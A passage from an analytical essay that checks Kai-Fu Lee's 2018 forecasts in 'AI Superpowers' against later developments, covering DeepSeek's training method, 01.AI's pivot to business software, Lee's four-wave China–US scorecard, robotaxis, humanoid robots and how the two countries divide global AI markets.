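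Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Older methods trained a second large network to estimate the model's expected score. Using the group average instead saves that computing. This method raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 71 percent on a hard American mathematics contest without using any human-written examples of reasoning.

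DeepSeek was following OpenAI, but it had to discover a method for itself, which it then published. Such work does not fit well into Lee's division between discovery and implementation.

### Cheap models, state money and "AI+"

DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights, and Alibaba and several start-ups also released strong open-weight models. Lee insists that competition drove these releases, not an organised government effort. That is plausible, because a company with little reputation abroad can win developers by giving its model away, and customers can run the model without sending their data to China. A price war had already begun in May 2024, when DeepSeek undercut its rivals and Alibaba responded with cuts of up to 97 percent.

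Competition among model developers looks like group buying again, but with less protection for the developers: if anyone can run a model, anyone can also sell access to it for little more than the cost of the computing. In *对话李开复*, an interview with Lee, Song (2026) notes that model prices fell after DeepSeek while the cost of training kept rising. Users gain from the lower prices, but it is hard to see how most developers will.

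In November 2026 Lee said that Chinese AI companies are "venture funded just like the American companies" and simply want to serve their investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares this with a PitchBook count of more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025 that involved investors with ties to the government. The claim and the count can both be true, since a guiding fund is supposed to earn a return, and the count doesn't show how much the state-linked investors put in or whether they influenced the companies. But Lee left out the local governments whose role he had praised in 2018 and the state-backed money his own company had taken the month before. As for profit, DeepSeek was an odd company to single out, given what Liang had said about his aims.

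Beijing's policy has moved closer to Lee's book. In August 2025 the State Council set out "AI+", a programme to put AI in factories, hospitals, shops and government offices. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' pursuit of "other axes of progress" partly to this policy focus and partly to constraints on the industry.

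Jeffrey Ding, one of Lee's critics in 2018, told *The Race for Global Domination in AI* that a government can build bridges and railways, but that companies will use AI only if it makes sense "from a profit perspective". Lee's experience as a salesman supports Ding's view. Chinese companies tend to buy from the lowest bidder, according to Song, and many AI projects end up as customer-service bots worth a few hundred thousand yuan each.

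### Lee's own company

01.AI had most of what Lee's book recommends: Sinovation's backing, $300 million from Alibaba and others, engineers from Huawei and ByteDance, and, by Lee's account, a $1 billion valuation. In late 2024 its Yi-Lightning model ranked sixth on a popular leaderboard, ahead of every other Chinese model and a version of GPT-4 from that May, according to CIW.

The company did then stop training its largest models, as reported. On 2 January 2025 it announced that most of its pre-training and infrastructure staff would move to Alibaba, and gave up chasing very large models, according to Huxiu's *零一万物三周年内部讲话* (2026), an account of an internal speech by Lee. The announcement came eighteen days before DeepSeek's R1, which did more to make the decision look wise than to cause it, although Stanciuc presents the retreat as a response to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V3 had appeared a week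 before the announcement, but a deal with Alibaba probably took longer than that to arrange. Lee told Song that building base models was a "resource war" that only a few companies would survive, and that he had asked how much money it would take to come first.

At the worst point in this change, a third of the company's desks were empty, according to Huxiu. The company now sells business software that helps executives make decisions, and it models itself on Palantir, the American company that builds data systems for governments and large businesses. One joint venture, with the Thai conglomerate CP Group, uses AI to improve egg production. Half of the company's business is outside China, Stanciuc reports.

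01.AI's orders reached 500 million yuan in 2025 and had passed 1.5 billion by May 2026, but its audited revenue for 2025 was only 250 million yuan, about $35 million. Lee hopes to break even in 2026, and Chang (2026), in *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot*, reports that the company plans to list the following year. In the internal speech in May 2026, Lee said he wanted 01.AI to become the first profitable Chinese company of the generative AI era, which implies that he thought none was profitable yet.

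## The four waves and the two-country forecast

01.AI now sells business software, which belongs to the wave of AI in which Lee gave China its worst odds. *AI Superpowers* scores China and the United States in all four waves, both for 2018 and for five years later, so its forecast can be checked against what happened.

### Clicks, records, sensors and machines

Internet AI learns from what people do online. Lee points out that a reader who clicks on one headline and skips another has labelled both for the algorithm. His example is Toutiao, a Chinese news app from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. According to *The 4 waves of AI* (Veuve, 2020), Toutiao's algorithms collect articles and videos from partners, pick a different selection for each reader and sometimes rewrite a title to win more clicks. McAfee was unimpressed, noting that an American site, Techmeme, had tried much the same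 thing and brought in human editors after its algorithm promoted pictures of scantily clad women. Toutiao also needed people, and in 2018, after Chinese regulators objected to its content, ByteDance said it would expand its team of reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

Business AI learns from records that organisations already keep. A bank knows which of its past borrowers repaid, and an algorithm can look for what they had in common. The book's example is Smart Finance, whose app makes millions of very small loans with almost no human involvement. Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations about a lending app of this kind that he had invested in. The app takes data from the applicant's phone and decides in about two seconds.

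Perception AI gets new data from cameras, microphones and other sensors. One KFC restaurant in China let customers pay by showing their faces to a camera linked to Alipay. Autonomous AI combines the other three waves and adds movement. Lee's examples include self-driving cars and swarms of drones that spray crops or put out forest fires.

Brown (2021), in *The Four Waves Of AI*, gives most of the scores:

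| Wave | China–US in 2018 | Lee's forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business AI | 10–90 | 30–70 |
| Perception AI | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous AI | 10–90 | 50–50 |

Lee doesn't say what the numbers measure. They could refer to revenue, users or technical quality, and the verdict on each wave depends on which one you choose. McAfee found it "a delicious irony" that an author so keen on data had none to support his forecasts.

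Lee did have some reasons for the scores. He told Gardels, in *The Great AI Duopoly*, that Chinese companies and public bodies were well behind American ones in keeping records that AI could use, which explains the low score for business AI. Veuve reports that Lee thought the long-run leader in autonomous AI would depend on what held the technology back. China would probably win if it was regulation, and the United States if it was engineering.

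### How the scores held up

In internet AI, Lee's 60–40 forecast was too generous to China on the two most obvious measures, users and revenue. Nearly four billion people a month were using at least one of Meta's apps at the end of 2023. ByteDance's TikTok had passed one billion in 2021, and Douyin, its Chinese version, had roughly 750 million. Revenue was closer, at about $120 billion for ByteDance in 2023 and $135 billion for Meta. Still, Lee was right to pick ByteDance, which had been a fraction of Meta's size when the book came out. By 2023, Instagram and YouTube had both copied TikTok's feed of short videos.

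He was also right that the United States would stay well ahead in business AI. Baidu, the Chinese search company, first disclosed its AI revenue in late 2025, reporting nearly $1.4 billion for the third quarter, according to TechNode (2025). Microsoft had put its AI sales at an annual rate of $13 billion in January 2025, or about $3.3 billion a quarter. The two figures split almost exactly 30–70, but this is mostly luck, since the companies define AI revenue differently and the comparison leaves out all other companies.

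Perception AI is the wave in which Lee expected China to dominate. In 2018 he said in BCG's *How AI Will Reshape Companies, Industries, and Nations* that four Chinese computer-vision companies led the world in putting it to use. Exports are one test of his forecast. The economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman counted 201 foreign deals for Chinese face-recognition technology up to 2021, and 128 for American. That split, about 61–39, is closer to Lee's score for 2018 than to his forecast of 80–20. The count omits China's huge home market, and including it would move the split towards 80–20.

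Wide use did not make the sellers profitable, however. SenseTime, one of the best-known Chinese vision companies, lost about 6.5 billion yuan in 2023 on revenue of 3.4 billion. Lee had also assumed that Chinese consumers would worry less about privacy than Americans. But public concern in China led to rules that, since June 2025, have barred companies from making a face scan the only way to verify identity when another method would work.

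### Cars, drones and robots

McAfee thought self-driving cars were "receding" when he reviewed the book. Snow and heavy rain blinded the sensors, and small changes to a road sign could fool the software. He noted that Lee was talking about driverless Ubers "in a couple of years". Lee's date was closer, since Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. But McAfee better predicted the pace, expecting AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes had serious consequences.

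China led in robotaxi rides in 2023. Baidu's Apollo Go gave about three million and Waymo about 700,000, although many of Baidu's cars still had a safety driver on board. Lee's forecast of an even split was reasonable.

Waymo then grew faster than Apollo Go, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, across 15 cities, according to 中财网's *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (2026). CNBC's *China’s Baidu says weekly robotaxi rides hit 250,000* reported that Apollo Go reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reported that April. traeai's summary of Baidu's results gives 3.2 million rides for the first quarter of 2026, or roughly 250,000 a week, with a weekly peak above 350,000.

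By September 2026 Waymo was giving about 357,000 rides a week in California alone. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, adds that its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, so the ride count makes the business look stronger than it is. The count is also of little use for comparing Waymo with Chinese operators other than Baidu. Scott (2026), in *Waymo Holds Robotaxi Lead As Chinese Rivals Close The Gap Globally*, reported that Waymo still led in June but that Chinese competition was intensifying.

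Lee expected Chinese regulators to be more patient than American ones, but in 2026 both restricted self-driving cars. According to Sacra's *China Enables Baidu's Robotaxi Lead*, China suspended new licences for vehicles of this type after a system failure in Wuhan stranded more than 100 Apollo Go cars on 31 March. In November, California banned Waymo from its freeways after the company's cars drove into construction zones. The state called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026).

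China's lead is much clearer in other machines. Shenzhen-based DJI makes roughly 70 percent of the world's consumer drones by most estimates. It already dominated that market in 2018, so Lee must have been thinking mainly of cars when he gave China only 10 points out of 100.

Humanoid robots are a better test because hardly anyone sold them then. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025. Three Chinese companies, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, shipped nearly 80 percent of them, while Tesla and the American start-up Figure shipped around 150 each. But these numbers are small, and they don't measure how useful the robots are. Many went to laboratories, shows and companies that were still working out what to do with them.

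### Lee's revised scorecard and the missing wave

VentureBeat reported a new assessment that Lee gave at the TED AI conference in San Francisco in 2025. He expected China to lead in consumer apps, where ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would "move a lot faster" than Meta and YouTube. He also put China ahead in building affordable robots. He expected the United States to keep its lead in research and in selling AI to businesses.

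Most of this agrees with the book. The biggest change is in robots, where he no longer expected the two countries to be even. China's factories could build robots cheaply and its venture capitalists were funding them, while American investors preferred language models and business software. He also gave a new reason for China's weakness in business AI, that Chinese companies aren't used to paying for software by subscription. In 2018 he had blamed untidy records, which better record-keeping would fix, but a reluctance to pay may last longer.

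Neither scorecard has an obvious place for general-purpose models like ChatGPT. Lee sorted AI by where its data came from, which worked while each system did one job. A large language model learns mostly from public text and can then be used in all four waves. It can recommend a product, search a company's records, interpret a photograph or help to control a robot. A country that leads in these models therefore gains something in every wave, so the four scores are no longer independent.

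They also contradicted Lee's description of the last wave. He described autonomous AI to the Council on Foreign Relations as AI "with arms and legs", and said it could not do strategic work across several domains. The first autonomous systems to reach offices in large numbers were agents, which are language models without bodies that carry out long tasks by operating software. Lee (2026) has since written a book about them for business leaders. According to its publisher, the best agents can now do a clever person's day of work in less time than a coffee break.

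### Why two countries, and which companies

Lee's forecast of a duopoly rests on a feedback loop in which users generate data and the data improves the product, which attracts more users. A newcomer with a slightly worse product attracts fewer users, collects less data and falls further behind. Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI was a new factor in maintaining monopolies, though he thought it could also help companies break into one another's markets.

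He applied the same reasoning to countries, predicting that those without AI giants of their own would supply data to foreign companies and lose jobs anyway. "These people will basically be data points", he said in an interview quoted in Quartz's *The list of countries that will benefit from the AI revolution*. He wrote in the book that other nations "will be left to pick up the scraps" (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

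Lee supports this with an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and he attributes 70 percent of that to the two countries. Quartz reported in 2017 that PwC's estimate included $7 trillion for China and $3.7 trillion for North America, which together make 68 percent of the total, but North America includes Canada and Mexico. More importantly, PwC was estimating growth in each region's whole economy, much of which would come from using AI. A country can get that kind of growth with imported software, so the estimate isn't evidence that two countries will own the technology.

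McAfee's objection to the loop was that data goes stale at different speeds. A labelled photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge is still useful after fifty years, but data on which news stories people want loses half its value in less than a day. A constant stream of users therefore gives a company an advantage in news, search and advertising, but matters less in photo recognition, where a rival can catch up once it has enough examples.

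That distinction explains much of what happened to Lee's "seven giants": Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft in the United States, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in China. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had billions of users and OpenAI had hardly any. Within two months, OpenAI had about 100 million. It had trained its model on text that was available to others, and it gained those users despite Google's years of search records.

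The Chinese giants had a similar surprise. In 2023 Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and dozens of start-ups were all building language models. Osawa and Yang say the local press called it "a war of 100 models". By March 2025 Lee expected three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance) and perhaps four American ones (xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) to survive, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). Of these seven, only Google and Alibaba were also on the earlier list of seven. A Bloomberg article from April 2026, *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*, credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the best AI tools and describes DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese start-up, as closing in.

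The old giants did better as investors and distributors. Microsoft backed OpenAI, Amazon and Google backed Anthropic, and Alibaba bought a large stake in Moonshot. Tencent put DeepSeek's model into its own chatbot, Yuanbao, and advertised it heavily. TMTPost's *Only DeepSeek, Alibaba, and ByteDance Will Survive AI Competition in China* reported that Yuanbao grew quickly while Baidu's older assistant stagnated. Tencent's users were valuable more as an audience for DeepSeek's model than as a source of data for Tencent's own.

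McAfee had argued that seven strong companies were plenty for a competitive market. The newcomers added more competition, which weakens Lee's account of monopoly but not the two-country forecast, since every newcomer was American or Chinese.

### The rest of the world

Lee's two-country forecast looks very good for frontier models, where no third country has come close to the United States or China. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from all of Europe. France has Mistral, a serious company but much smaller than the leading American developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, but its parent company is American.

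The forecast looks worse on profits. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, earned more than $50 billion in 2025, and more than half its revenue came from AI and other high-performance computing. SK Hynix of South Korea made record profits from the memory those chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns. These suppliers were getting much more than scraps, while most Chinese model developers were still losing money. Lee left the suppliers out because he thought computing power would stop being the deciding factor.

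His forecast of how the two countries would divide the world's users has held up less well. In 2018 he expected American technology to dominate in Europe and Chinese companies to win large shares of Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East, as Axios' *The future of U.S.-China tech fiefdoms* (2018) reported. He told Gardels that China would expand by investing in local firms, while American companies would offer the same platform everywhere. A few months later he told Kharpal (2019), in *The ‘splinternet’*, that if you counted the Chinese and American apps on everyone's phones in five years, "it would be fifty-fifty".

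Lee's forecast of where Chinese apps would succeed soon proved wrong. He named India first among the places adopting them, but in June 2020, after a deadly clash on the border, India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat. Chinese apps did well in the United States, where he had expected them to struggle. TikTok had about 170 million American users by 2024, and the shopping app Temu was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the country in both 2023 and 2024.

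Governments did more than user habits to divide the internet. China already blocked Google when the book came out, and it later blocked ChatGPT. A 2024 American law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business. In January 2026, ByteDance handed most of that business to a joint venture led by other investors and kept a stake of just under 20 percent.

Elsewhere, countries often use both American and Chinese AI. Apollo Go's driverless taxis began commercial service in Dubai in April 2026, according to Sacra, and the United Arab Emirates is also building a huge data-centre campus with OpenAI. Singapore's national AI programme used Meta's Llama for its Southeast Asian language model, then built a new version on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025.

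The Singapore project depends on a foreign model, Qwen, much as Lee would have predicted. But Qwen is open-weight, so the project can use it without sending data to Alibaba. In 2018 Lee had expected countries like Singapore to be sources of data, but at the TED AI conference he recommended open models to countries that want a "sovereign model" suited to their own language.
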